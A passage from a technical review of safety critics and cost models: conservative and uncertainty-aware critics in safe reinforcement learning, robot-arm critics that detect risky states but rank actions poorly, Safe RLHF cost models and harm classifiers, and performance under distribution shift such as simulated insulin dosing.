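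Each critic's map was compared with the true map in CarGoal2, a simulated task in which a car must reach a goal among 20 hazards. Lower numbers are better.

| Error in the cost map | Standard critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 0.58 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Contrast between safe and hazardous areas | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| How concentrated the hazards are | 2.50 | 3.02 | 2.16 |

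The conservative critic had by far the least accurate slopes but the smallest error in contrast, although the differences in contrast are within the reported spread. So a critic can distort the slopes badly and still separate hazardous areas from safe ones about as well as the other critics.

The last column is Bethell and colleagues' remedy, which applies caution mainly where the critic is uncertain. For each recorded step, they calculate:

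u = gᵀ (Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + δI)⁻¹ g

The vector g lists how much the estimate changes with a small change in each of the network's weights, the sum runs over every step in the same batch, and δI is a small correction that keeps the calculation stable. The number u is large when an estimate depends on weights that the batch hardly constrains. The method then multiplies the conservative push by log(1 + u), and doubles it if the predicted cost is above the batch average. The printed formula for the push probably contains an error, because its sign is the opposite of what the text describes and would lower the estimates for untried actions.

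A second step is meant to reduce the uncertainty itself. For each of the most uncertain cases, it finds similar cases with low uncertainty and moves the estimate towards a weighted average of their costs. This assumes that similar states have similar costs, which is not true near a sharp boundary, as with the particles at speeds of 1.4 and 1.6.

The new critic's slope error was 83% lower than the standard critic's and 95% lower than the conservative one's. The effect on behaviour was less clear. Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations, but this figure comes from one task, CarButton1, and is relative to an agent with no safety mechanism. The average cost on that task was 9.50 for that agent, about 6.0 with the new critic, 5.96 with the standard critic and 5.57 with the conservative one. All four exceeded the budget of 5.

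In ten test runs on CarGoal2 after training, the agent with the new critic had an average cost of 20.3, compared with 27.0 for the conservative critic and 31.2 for the standard one. The costs varied so much between runs that this order could be chance. All three averages were well above the budget, which was again 5, even though the new critic's slope was much more accurate.

Conservatism also didn't always stop the agent from completing its task. On CarButton2, where a car has to press the right button among hazards, the agent succeeded in 80% of runs with the conservative critic, none with the standard critic, and all with the new critic.

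For an audit, the uncertainty score u may be more useful than the improved map. The critic's errors rose almost steadily with u, so an auditor could use u to decide which of the critic's estimates to check first. Bethell and colleagues call the uncertainty well calibrated, but a steady rise shows only that u ranks the errors correctly, not that it predicts their size.

### What a biased critic can still tell an auditor

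If an agent uses an inflated estimate to filter its actions, that estimate predicts what the agent will avoid better than a corrected one would, even though the corrected one would better predict accidents. For example, a robot that refuses to enter an unfamiliar corridor because the critic scores it at 0.4 is treating the corridor as dangerous, even if the true risk is 0.02.

Low scores from such a critic are stronger evidence than high ones, because the critic is deliberately biased towards high scores. A high score could come from real danger or from a lack of data. A low score still does not prove safety, because the guarantee covers only the average.

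With enough recorded outcomes, an auditor could try to undo the bias. If 10% of the states that score 0.4 lead to harm, the auditor can read a score of 0.4 as a risk of about 0.1. This works well only if equal scores are inflated by similar amounts. In Chen and colleagues' plots for the double integrator, the inflation was uneven and seemed to follow the slope of the true safety value. A familiar state with a risk of 0.3 and an unfamiliar one with a risk of 0.02 could both score 0.4, and no single correction would be right for both.

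An auditor who has the training data can do better by training a second critic with α = 0 and comparing the two. A large gap between their scores would show that the first critic's high score comes mostly from the added caution. If both scores are high, the data indicate danger. The second critic could also make errors, including underestimates that a policy would learn to seek out.

### Risk calculated from a known model

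None of these difficulties with levels arises if someone can write down how the environment works. Rieder and colleagues start from a model that lists the probability of every next state, and calculate the risk of an action directly:

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, and h is the number of steps remaining. The risk of a state is the probability of a violation within those h steps if the agent behaves as safely as possible. The calculation uses no trained network and no discount, so the result is a true probability, and a cut-off sets the highest acceptable probability of a violation.

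One of their examples is Frozen Lake, a maze with holes in the ice, where each move has a 5% chance of slipping in another direction. They set the highest acceptable risk at 0.075. In one square, the method forbids a move north and lists chains of events that end in a hole, with a combined probability of 0.08. That is only 0.005 above the limit, which is enough to forbid the move but smaller than the errors one would expect from a learned critic.

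The calculation is fast for small problems. A lake of 50 by 50 squares took about 15 seconds, and the three-lane driving task took 50 seconds. The calculation becomes impractical with many variables, because each one multiplies the number of states. Exact reachability calculations have the same problem, and Chen and colleagues put the usual limit at four or five variables. A camera image has thousands, so they trained a network for the racing car.

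A risk calculated from a model is also only as accurate as the model. Chen and colleagues tested this on the race track with safety values calculated from a simplified model of a car. When a controller based on these values took over near the edge of the road, with a safety margin of 4.2 metres, a car driven at random completed more than 80% of a lap, compared with 0.5% without the controller.

They then paired the same kind of controller with a driver that was learning to race. At first the car completed almost 80% of a lap, compared with just over 5% for the driver alone. As the driver learned to go faster, the car completed less of the lap. The controller responded to danger by braking fully and steering towards the centre of the track, which was supposed to be optimal but made the car lose its grip and spin at higher speeds. The simplified model did not include skidding, so the calculation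 rated some states as recoverable when the car in the simulator could not recover from them.

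## Robot arms: spotting a dangerous state and choosing a safe action

The tests on the moving particle and Dubins' car measured whether a critic could separate safe states from unsafe ones. If an agent uses a critic to pick its actions, the critic must also separate safe actions from unsafe ones in the same state. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) measured both abilities in critics for simulated robot arms. The critics were good at recognising dangerous states but little better than chance at choosing between actions.

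### Sixteen options and an exact simulator

The robots run on vision-language-action policies, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Each query returns a chunk of ten small actions that together last half a second. The robot carries out the first five, then queries the policy again. The policy has a random element, so querying it 16 times in the same state gives 16 different chunks. The robot would normally use the first chunk, which Bolla calls the nominal chunk.

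The tasks come mainly from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm moves household objects. An episode counts as unsafe if an object that isn't part of the task moves more than 5 mm, a contact force exceeds 200 newtons, the arm hits itself, or a carried object tilts too far. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten longer tasks, a policy called π0.5 completed the task in 88.0% of episodes, but only 70.5% of episodes were free of these violations.

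A simulator can save its state, run one chunk of actions, check for violations, then return to the saved state and try the next chunk. Bolla first used this method as a safety filter. If the nominal chunk would cause a violation, the robot took the option with the fewest predicted violations, or one of two short lifting motions if no option was safe. The share of safe episodes on LIBERO-10 rose from 70.5% to 94.0%. But the simulation took 5 to 8 seconds when the nominal chunk was unsafe, and the robot needs a new decision every quarter of a second. A learned critic could be much faster.

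Bolla trained six critics to predict the probability that a chunk causes a violation within its ten steps. The critics learned from the simulator's labels for all 16 options at each of 46,202 decisions, about 739,000 labels in total. Five critics received the option along with exact object positions, the policy's internal features or camera images. The sixth received only the state, so it gave all 16 options the same score.

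### Good detection, poor ranking

On object layouts held out of training, the five critics that received the option had pooled AUROCs of 0.778 to 0.864. Pooled AUROC compares unsafe and safe cases from different decisions. The critic that received only the state also scored 0.864, so receiving the option did not improve the best pooled score.

Bolla then compared options within the same state, which is possible only at what the paper calls contested decisions, where some of the 16 options are safe and others are not. Across 289 of these, the five critics had an average AUROC of 0.551 to 0.560, barely better than guessing. Even exact object positions didn't help much, and training a critic specifically to rank the options made no real difference.

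The critics had learned the average risk of each state, but very little about how much each action's risk differed from that average (the cost advantage, Q_C − V_C).

The best critic probably did choose better than chance, though. At 104 contested decisions where the nominal chunk was unsafe, its top choice was safe 56% of the time (95% interval 47% to 64%), compared with 39% for a random choice. A robot relying on that critic would still have chosen an unsafe option in 44% of these cases, even though a safe one was always available.

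### How a critic can score well without ranking anything

Suppose a robot can take four actions at a cluttered shelf, three of them unsafe, and four at a nearly empty table, one of them unsafe. For each state, a critic outputs the fraction of actions that are unsafe, whichever action the robot chooses.

| State | Unsafe options | Safe options | Critic's score for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered shelf | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
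| Nearly empty table | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |

The four unsafe options and four safe ones form 16 pairs. In nine, the unsafe option is at the shelf and the safe one is at the table, so the critic ranks them correctly. In six, both options are in the same state and tie, which counts as half. In the last pair, the unsafe option is at the table and the safe one is at the shelf, so the critic gets it wrong. The pooled AUROC is therefore:

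(9 + 6 × ½) / 16 = 0.75

Within each state, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. The critic is also perfectly calibrated (75% of the options that score 0.75 are unsafe), so a calibration test would not reveal the problem either.

Adding one state where all four options are unsafe and score 1, and another where all four are safe and score 0, raises the pooled AUROC to 0.94. The within-state AUROC stays at 0.5 because neither new state has both safe and unsafe options to rank. Robot data consist mostly of states like these. Only 1,641 of Bolla's 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) were contested, so a critic could do very well on the data as a whole without learning to compare options.

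### What an auditor can read from such a critic

A critic like this can identify dangerous states without showing which actions are dangerous. An auditor could use it to list the riskiest scenes in a day's recordings. But if the robot is reaching past a glass and every option scores about 0.7, the auditor knows the situation is risky but not whether reaching left or right is more dangerous, since small differences between the scores could be mostly noise.

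Subtracting the state's average risk doesn't solve this. *Mulligan* (Ankile, Dong and colleagues, 2026) points out that this average is the same for every action, so subtracting it leaves the ranking unchanged. A better check is to train a second critic without the action as an input and compare the two critics' pooled scores. If the scores match, they are no evidence that the original critic can tell actions apart.

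The problem also limits what a robot can do with the estimate. If the critic scores all the options alike, a filter that rejects options scoring above a threshold will reject all of them or none. The robot can then use the estimate to decide when to stop, but not to choose a safe way to continue.

Stopping or backing away may often be enough. Bolla tried a version of the filter that considered only the two lifting motions when the nominal chunk was unsafe, without ranking the policy's other options. Its safety rate was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on LIBERO-Spatial, a set of shorter tasks, and within 3.5 points on LIBERO-10. However, this version still used the exact simulator to decide whether the nominal chunk was unsafe and whether lifting would be better, and a learned critic might make both decisions badly.

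### Whether more data would help

The shortage of contested decisions is one plausible reason for the poor ranking. In a later check, Bolla retrained some critics on a quarter of the contested decisions and others on all of them. Ranking improved slightly with the larger set, but how often the critics picked a safe option did not change detectably. Giving the existing contested decisions more weight, or training on them alone, didn't measurably help. This suggests the critics need more distinct examples rather than repetition of the same ones.

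*DiVeR* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives more reason for optimism about weighting. The method samples 32 chunks at each training state and measures how widely the policy's internal representations of them vary. States with more variation get more weight in training a verifier, a network that scores options by how likely they are to lead to success. A real robot arm succeeded in 69 of 96 attempts with the weighted verifier, 63 with an unweighted one and 56 with the policy alone. The gap of six attempts could be chance, but weighting also raised success in simulated kitchen tasks, from 50.6% to 54.7% with π0.5. The method targets task success, and Bolla does not test its use for safety.

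More data may not be enough if the outcome depends on details that the critic can't observe. Bolla tested this by adding small errors to the object positions used by the simulator. With a median error of 2.35 mm on LIBERO-Spatial, the simulator still detected unsafe nominal chunks with an AUROC of 0.95, but its rate of picking a safe option fell from 100% to 61%, compared with 28% for picking at random. An error of a few millimetres can change which of several similar movements will knock a bowl, even when it hardly affects how close the gripper is to the bowl.

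When Bolla counted every type of violation, even a median error of 0.01 mm reduced the share of safe choices on LIBERO-Spatial to 82%. No camera-based critic could be expected to get those cases right. Selection was much less sensitive to position error on LIBERO-10, where the share was still 82% with an error of 9.42 mm. Imprecise positions therefore can't fully explain the critics' poor ranking, especially as one critic received the exact positions.

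Learned models that predict the future explicitly did no better. A model of how objects move had a within-state AUROC of 0.571, and one that predicts image features scored about 0.45. The video model Cosmos Policy predicted the positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm, worse than the 5.8 mm error from assuming they would stay still.

These critics failed to rank actions, but they all learned from one policy's behaviour and were tested in simulation, so the result may not hold for every safety critic. A policy with more varied options might produce more contested decisions and make the differences between actions easier to learn.

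### The same gap in predicting success

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *Beyond End-Task Success*, found the same pattern in robots that reuse stored experiences, such as recorded demonstrations. These robots usually choose the experience whose original scene looks most like the current one. Pathak and Krishna ran every stored experience in every test scene in simulation, then split the chance of success into parts:

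T(i, q) = g(q) + h(i, q) + ε

Here T(i, q) is the chance that experience i works in scene q, g(q) is how easy the scene is for all experiences, h(i, q) is how well experience i suits that scene, and ε is noise. A score that tracks only g can predict many outcomes correctly. But g is the same for every experience in a scene, so only h helps the robot choose among them.

Visual similarity had a lower AUROC within scenes than across them in 62 of 65 cases. With 50 stored experiences to choose from, the pooled AUROC was 0.71 to 0.76. Within a scene it was 0.45 to 0.52 for four of the five ways of measuring similarity.

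In *Beyond Visual Quality*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested the value estimate that Cosmos Policy produces alongside its actions. They reset a simulator to 48 recorded states and ran 16 options from each. The value estimate had a within-state AUROC of 0.54, but this figure comes from only six states, because in the other 42 the options all succeeded or all failed. In a further test of 64 states, 13 had both successful and failed options. Choosing options by estimated value succeeded 51.6% of the time, compared with 50.2% for random choice and 59.4% for always picking a successful option when one existed.

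Such tests are much harder on a physical robot, which can't return to exactly the same moment 16 times. Ankile and colleagues trained critics to predict task success on real robot arms and had them score many possible actions in recorded scenes. The scores depended only weakly or inconsistently on the action. The robot had carried out just one action in each scene, so they couldn't check whether the others would have been better. They warn that a critic could raise its AUROC on such data merely by telling easy states from hard ones. Their offline tests didn't identify a best critic, and when they then tried three critics on one task, the robot succeeded in 36 of 50 attempts with each.

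Some critics do rank options well within a state. *Value-Guided Adaptive Action Chunking for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a reward critic to choose how much of a planned chunk of actions an agent should carry out before replanning. On one puzzle task, the researchers ran two lengths from the same simulated state and found that the critic had picked the better one in 91% of pairs, compared with 74% for always choosing the longer one. Choosing a length is a narrower problem than choosing between different movements.

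Small improvements in pooled accuracy can also matter a lot. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) compares reward critics with and without information about the action. On a task with cubes, the critic without this information was about 57% accurate, and adding it raised accuracy by only a few points. The agent's success rate still rose greatly, because the added accuracy came from distinguishing between the actions it could take.

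### What robot failure detectors measure

Many recent systems monitor a robot and predict whether its current attempt will fail. The usual test compares whole failed attempts with whole successful ones. *SAFE* (2025), for example, uses a policy's internal features and reports AUROC from one score per attempt. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports an AUROC of 1.00 on LIBERO-Spatial and 0.84 for its best monitor on a physical robot. The 0.84 has a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and the monitors had at most 14 failures per task to learn from.

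Other evaluations also measure when the alarm comes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) counts alarms that come before the failure separately. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports AUROC for individual moments as well as whole attempts. This helps an auditor find when an attempt started to go wrong, but it doesn't compare the actions available at one moment.

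*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that samples several actions in the same state. It raises an alarm when the robot's observations are unfamiliar and the sampled actions are highly uncertain, with both thresholds calibrated on successful attempts. It combines the samples into one uncertainty score and doesn't rank them. The detector may be adequate for calling a human operator, but its scores are not evidence about which action would have avoided the failure.

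The closest comparison to Bolla's critics is the collision predictor in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026). Its pooled AUROC was 0.88, and a version without information about the action reached 0.84. Zhong and colleagues planned an offline test of whether actions chosen using the predictor would be safer than the robot's default, but they list it as "not executed".

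They used the predictor to choose actions in a simulator. Without any other safety system, it reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 18% to 9%, which suggests it could distinguish between some of the options. The robot chose from a more varied set than Bolla's, including movements from a planner and a library of skills, so the differences may have been easier to detect. The choice also depended on predicted progress, uncertainty and the smoothness of the movement, any of which could have helped avoid collisions. Scoring the options from the same states and running each one would show how much of the improvement came from the collision estimate.

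## Cost models for language models

The cost signal for a language model has to come from people's judgements, because no instrument can measure whether a paragraph is harmful in the way a simulator can check whether a robot arm moved a bowl by 5 mm. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score, which combines helpfulness and harm in a single number.

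In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Their annotators first marked each answer as safe or unsafe, where safe meant posing no risk in any of 14 categories, such as self-harm, privacy violation and financial crime. They then ranked answers to the same prompt once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model, while the harmlessness rankings and safety labels trained a cost model.

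Asking about helpfulness and safety separately made the annotators slightly more consistent. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave one overall preference.

### A score whose sign has a meaning

For each pair of answers, the cost model's loss is:

loss = −log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(y₂))

C(y) is the cost of answer y, and y₁ is the answer the annotator ranked as more harmful. The label s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns any number into a probability.

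The first term trains the model to rank answers. It depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change it. The other two terms fix the zero point by pushing the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Dai and colleagues interpret zero as the score of an imaginary answer on the border between safe and unsafe. Under this interpretation, σ(C) is the probability that an annotator would rank an answer with score C as more harmful than the borderline one. This probability is 0.88 for a score of 2 and 0.12 for −2.

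A cost model trained on data from all three rounds of the project ranked 70.4% of test pairs correctly and gave 85.8% of answers the right sign.

### Training under an average limit

Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise reward while keeping the cost of every answer at or below zero. That is hard to enforce, so they used a Lagrange multiplier to limit the average cost instead. The limit was 0 in the first round and −3 in the next two. On their evaluation prompts, annotators flagged 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful and 2.45% of the final model's.

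A limit on average cost works differently here than in the robot tasks, where costs are never negative. A harmless answer can have a cost well below zero, so three answers at −3 cancel out one at +9. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, used reward and cost scores to relabel pairs of answers, then trained a model on the new preferences without reinforcement learning. One version met a limit of zero with an average cost of −0.58, but the reported spread was 16.70, so close to half of its answers could have scored as unsafe.

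Some later methods change how the limit works. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) requires the trained model to meet the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trades reward against cost while the model generates an answer.

### The cost critic

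The cost model scores only finished answers. But a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and training it requires identifying which tokens led to the final score. Safe RLHF therefore also trains a cost critic, which predicts the final score from a partial answer.

The critic's forecast and the cost model's score can differ sharply within one answer. An early Safe RLHF model was asked about the ideal murder weapon. It said it could not answer, then discussed which weapons would suit. A good critic should have forecast a fairly low cost just after the refusal and a higher one as the discussion began, while the cost model would have given one score at the end.

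This critic's estimates would need careful reading because an average can hide a risk of harm. If, from a certain point, the model has a 20% chance of writing something with a cost of +5 and an 80% chance of refusing at a cost of −10, the expected cost is −7, which looks very safe despite the 20% chance of harm.

The critic's training target includes a drift penalty as well as harm. Dai and colleagues added half of this penalty to the cost to stop the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. With their settings, a 200-token answer in which every token is 10% more likely than under the starting model gains almost 1 point of cost, enough to move a borderline answer from safe to unsafe.

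Dai and colleagues do not report how accurate the cost critic was, and no published study seems to have inspected it. The closest work is on other critics. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small policy to steer a language model by amplifying one internal feature per token, and examined the critic trained with it, which predicted reward. The critic's values separated successes from failures on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests where the reward was for refusing. The pattern was reversed on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

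In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) trained a critic on a language model's internal activations to predict how a partial answer would turn out. Their system uses these predictions to choose between possible continuations, so the critic affects what the user sees. The system raised the share of safe answers to 91.04% for an unaligned model and 100% for a Safe RLHF model. These figures measure the whole system's output, not the accuracy of the critic's predictions.

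Many language models offer no critic to inspect. Cho and colleagues point out that two common training methods, DPO and GRPO, don't use one.

### What an alarm is worth

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, tested the original cost model on 1,000 answers from the Safe RLHF test data, 534 labelled unsafe and 466 labelled safe. They compared it with their own cost model, which learns only from safe and unsafe labels, without rankings. For this test, they trained their model on the Safe RLHF training data.

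| | Original cost model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers flagged | 534 of 534 (100%) | 526 of 534 (98.5%) |
| Safe answers flagged | 422 of 466 (90.6%) | 22 of 466 (4.7%) |
| Safe answers cleared | 44 of 466 (9.4%) | 444 of 466 (95.3%) |
| Alarms that were correct | 534 of 956 (55.9%) | 526 of 548 (96.0%) |
| All answers judged correctly | 57.8% | 97.0% |

The original model's alarms carried almost no information, because 55.9% of the answers it flagged were unsafe, compared with 53.4% of all answers. Its clearances were much more informative, since all 44 answers it cleared were safe, but it cleared very few.

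An even smaller share of alarms is correct when harm is rare. If the error rates stayed the same and 2.45% of answers were harmful, as for the final Safe RLHF model, only 2.7% of the original model's alarms would be correct, compared with about 34% of the rival's.

The 57.8% accuracy is hard to reconcile with the 85.8% that Dai and colleagues reported. Pandit and colleagues may have used a different version of the cost model, a different cut-off or differently formatted inputs. If the model ranked the answers well but its scores were all shifted upwards, it would produce this pattern of no misses and many false alarms, and moving the cut-off would fix most of the errors. An AUROC would help show whether the model ranks the answers well, but the comparison gives only counts at one cut-off.

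In another of their tests, human experts reviewed a Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The original cost model rated 94 answers as safe, and the experts agreed on 86 of them. The rival rated 786 as safe, and the experts agreed on 714. Both models were right about 91% of the time when they rated an answer as safe, but the rival did so about eight times as often. The original model had detected every unsafe answer in the first test, but it missed eight in this one.

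The rival was also sometimes more lenient than people. Pandit and colleagues' own language model answered XSTest's 250 harmless prompts, and the rival counted 241 of the answers as correct, while people counted 225. Pandit and colleagues present the rival's high score as evidence of close agreement with human judgement, but at least 16 of its verdicts must have differed from the human ones.

Pandit and colleagues blame the false alarms partly on the ranking term. When an annotator ranks one safe answer as more harmful than another, this term pushes the first answer's score up. They argue that comparisons outnumber labels as the number of answers per prompt grows. Five answers, for example, form ten pairs but have only five labels. In their worked example, a safe answer compared with another at −0.9 ends up at +0.1, on the unsafe side of zero.

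This argument doesn't match the loss that Dai and colleagues published, which includes both answers' labels again for every pair, so comparisons never outnumber label terms. With one label term per comparison, the best score for the answer in the example is half of −0.9, or −0.45, which is still safe. More generally, if the scores could vary freely and the rankings never contradicted the labels, this loss would not push any safe answer's score above zero. A real network can still score a safe answer above zero, because changing its weights to fit one answer also changes the scores of others.

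The other possible explanation for why the cost model flags refusals is that it reacts to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe score to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". But the evidence is mainly selected examples. A better test would edit one word at a time and measure the change in score, as Naderi and colleagues did with objects in Crafter.

Newer harm classifiers vary widely in how well they are calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured expected calibration error, the average gap between a classifier's confidence and how often it is right, across seven test sets that included Safe RLHF data. The error was 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3 and 25.8 for the smallest Granite Guardian model. The paper's own classifier had the lowest error, at 8.8.

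### One score for each kind of harm

The original cost model combines all 14 categories into one number, so it can't show whether an answer scored badly for encouraging violence or for revealing someone's address. A network with one output per category could show this if the outputs are accurate and don't all measure the same general badness.

In *Multi-head Reward Aggregation Guided by Entropy*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model with ten heads, one for each safety rule, such as respecting privacy or avoiding discrimination. The training ratings came from another language model, Llama 3 70B. The researchers then measured how often the heads picked the better answer in safety tests.

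| Scoring method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One head chosen at random | 76.4% |
| Ordinary single-score reward model | 82.7% |
| Average of all ten heads | 85.5% |
| Average that gives less weight to heads with widely spread ratings | 88.5% |

Averaging the heads helped, so they can't be exact copies, but it would also have helped if all ten measured the same thing with different random errors. The test compares each head with people's overall preference, so it doesn't show whether the privacy head detects privacy violations. Even a perfect privacy head would score poorly on questions about weapons.

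There are good reasons to expect the scores from such heads to be correlated. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), each head is a different weighted sum of the same internal features, and the theory assumes that the heads' combined score rises with overall preference. Better answers tend to be better in several ways at once. That paper deals mainly with qualities such as correctness and coherence, but harms can overlap too. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training harm classifiers, annotators could assign several harm categories to the same example.

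*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that categories can be separated. It scores prompts, not answers, for each kind of harm. The scores distinguished prompts in a category from unrelated ones with AUROCs of 0.739 to 0.857, although a single general harm score copied into every category could do equally well if the unrelated prompts were mostly harmless. The prompt's main category was also among its highest scores far more often than chance, which a copied score could not achieve. The scores therefore contain some information about the type of harm, though they are often wrong.

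Naming the right categories is still difficult. *Opir* (2026) compared four classifiers that score every category. On one of its 17 test sets, drawn from conversations with predators, they were only 39% to 47% accurate. The comparison left out several well-known safety models, including WildGuard and Qwen3Guard, because they write a text explanation instead of scoring every category.

The category labels may be inconsistent across benchmarks. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) checked whether different benchmarks rank language models the same way for the same type of harm. In three categories, the ranking depended more on the benchmark than on the category. A head that accurately predicts "harassment" as one benchmark defines it could be wrong under another benchmark's definition.

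An auditor could check whether a head measures something distinct from general harmfulness by testing it only on harmful answers. A useful privacy head should rank privacy violations above equally serious answers about violence. This is the same idea as comparing a robot's options within one state.

### Whose judgement the score carries

A cost model's score predicts what annotators would say. Dai and colleagues started theirs from the same base model as the language model it scored, but trained it separately. The cost model gives an answer the same score whoever wrote it, so the score can't show what the writer expected.

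The score also depends on choices unrelated to the language model. In *Aegis2.0*, annotators labelled 15,012 of 29,048 examples as unsafe and another 3,840 as "Needs Caution". The unsafe share is 52% if "Needs Caution" counts as safe, as the researchers chose for one classifier, and 65% if it counts as unsafe. Given the same answers, a classifier trained on the second version would probably flag more of them as unsafe.

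None of the 14 Safe RLHF categories clearly covers code with an accidental security flaw, so the cost model could score such code as safe even if the language model that wrote it could identify the flaw.

The cost critic is closer to an expectation than the cost model is, because it forecasts how this particular model's unfinished answer will turn out. But it still forecasts the annotators' verdict, and like the cost model, it influences the language model only through training, not while the model is answering a user. When Pandit and colleagues replaced the original cost model with their own and kept the rest of the Safe RLHF method, the share of answers that people judged safe rose from 64.0% to 75.3%. The language model clearly responded to the cost signal, but it could have done so by learning which requests to refuse, without learning to forecast harm.

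Finding the model's own forecast would require looking at its activations. Ji and colleagues' critic suggests that the activations contain useful information about how an answer will turn out, but the model may not use that information, as with Luo and colleagues' maze readout. An experimenter could test this by pausing the model partway through an answer, altering the activations that predict a harmful ending, and checking whether the rest of the answer changes.

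## Insulin dosing and walking robots under changed conditions

Most of the accuracy figures so far come from tests that resemble the critic's training. When conditions change, a cost critic can be badly wrong without any sign of it, because it returns a number for any input of the right size. A risk estimate of 0.02 looks the same whether the critic was trained on thousands of similar cases or none.

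Experience corrects such errors slowly, because harm is usually rare. Suppose a delivery robot's critic estimates a 2% risk of collision per trip on wet tiles, when the true risk is 10%. The robot has a 12% chance of completing 20 trips without a collision, and until one happens, the critic has no examples of collisions on wet tiles to learn from.

Researchers call a difference between training conditions and later ones a distribution shift. It can affect a cost estimate in three ways.

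| What changes | Example | Why the old estimate goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The observations | Fog, or a new camera | The same danger produces a different input |
| The world's response | A wet floor | The same action has a different outcome |
| The policy | A faster driving style | The agent's later actions differ from those the forecast assumes |

An auditor can sometimes detect a change in the observations by comparing them with the training data. A slippery floor or a faster policy is harder to detect, because each camera image may look ordinary.

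### Patients the agent had not treated

*Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tests a change in how the environment responds to an agent's actions. The agent recommends insulin doses and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Insulin lowers blood glucose and food raises it. The agent receives 14 quantities, including the latest glucose reading, its trend and the amount of injected insulin still active, but not the patient's sensitivity to insulin, which varies a lot from person to person.

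Policies trained with eight safe reinforcement learning algorithms each learned from a single simulated patient and then treated nine others. For four of the algorithms, the table shows the share of time glucose was outside the target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL, along with a clinical risk index.

| Algorithm | Time out of range, training patient | Time out of range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
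|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 12.7% | 23.3% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| PPO-Lag | 14.7% | 24.8% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| FOCOPS | 11.9% | 24.6% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| PCPO | 63.3% | 61.3% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Kwon and colleagues give more than 80% of time in range and a risk index below 5 as examples of safety requirements. Seven of the eight algorithms met both requirements with the training patient but neither with the new patients. The eighth, PCPO, never learned to control glucose properly, so its performance had little room to decline.

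The study shows that the policies became less safe, but it did not measure any critic's estimates, so it does not show how far their cost forecasts were off. Still, the set-up implies that a critic with the same inputs as the policies must be wrong about some patients. Suppose two patients have identical readings, but the same dose lowers one patient's glucose by 40 mg/dL and the other's by 80. The critic would give both the same forecast, even though one is in much more danger.

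To protect new patients, Kwon and colleagues added a predictive shield that checks the policy's recommendations before they take effect. A separate network forecasts glucose over the next two hours for several combinations of insulin dose and meal. If the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that combination much less likely to be chosen. The network adapts to each patient by finding the mix of typical glucose responses that best fits the patient's recent data.

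For type 2 diabetes with an insulin pump, the shield raised PPO-Lag's time in range by 14.2 percentage points to 93.0%, and CPO's by 13.5 points to 95.1%. For type 1 diabetes, the average gain across all eight algorithms was smaller, at 4.5 points. For type 2 without a pump, PPO-Lag gained 4.5 points, but patients' glucose became more variable. The shield did little for PCPO, because the shield only adjusts the probabilities of actions the policy already proposes.

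The shield's network used the patient's recent history to adapt, and a cost critic with the same history might adapt too, so these gains don't show that forecasting glucose is inherently better than forecasting cost. But a glucose forecast is much easier for an auditor to check than a forecast of rare accidents, because the patient's readings show within two hours how far off it was, whether or not the patient came to harm.

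### A walking robot on uneven ground

Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, measured a critic's errors. Their critic estimates the chance that a simulated four-legged robot will get through the next few time steps without a fall or another event that ends the episode. They recommend looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead, although their list of settings gives 5. In their tests, a window of 50 steps made the critic harder to train and often too cautious in new conditions.

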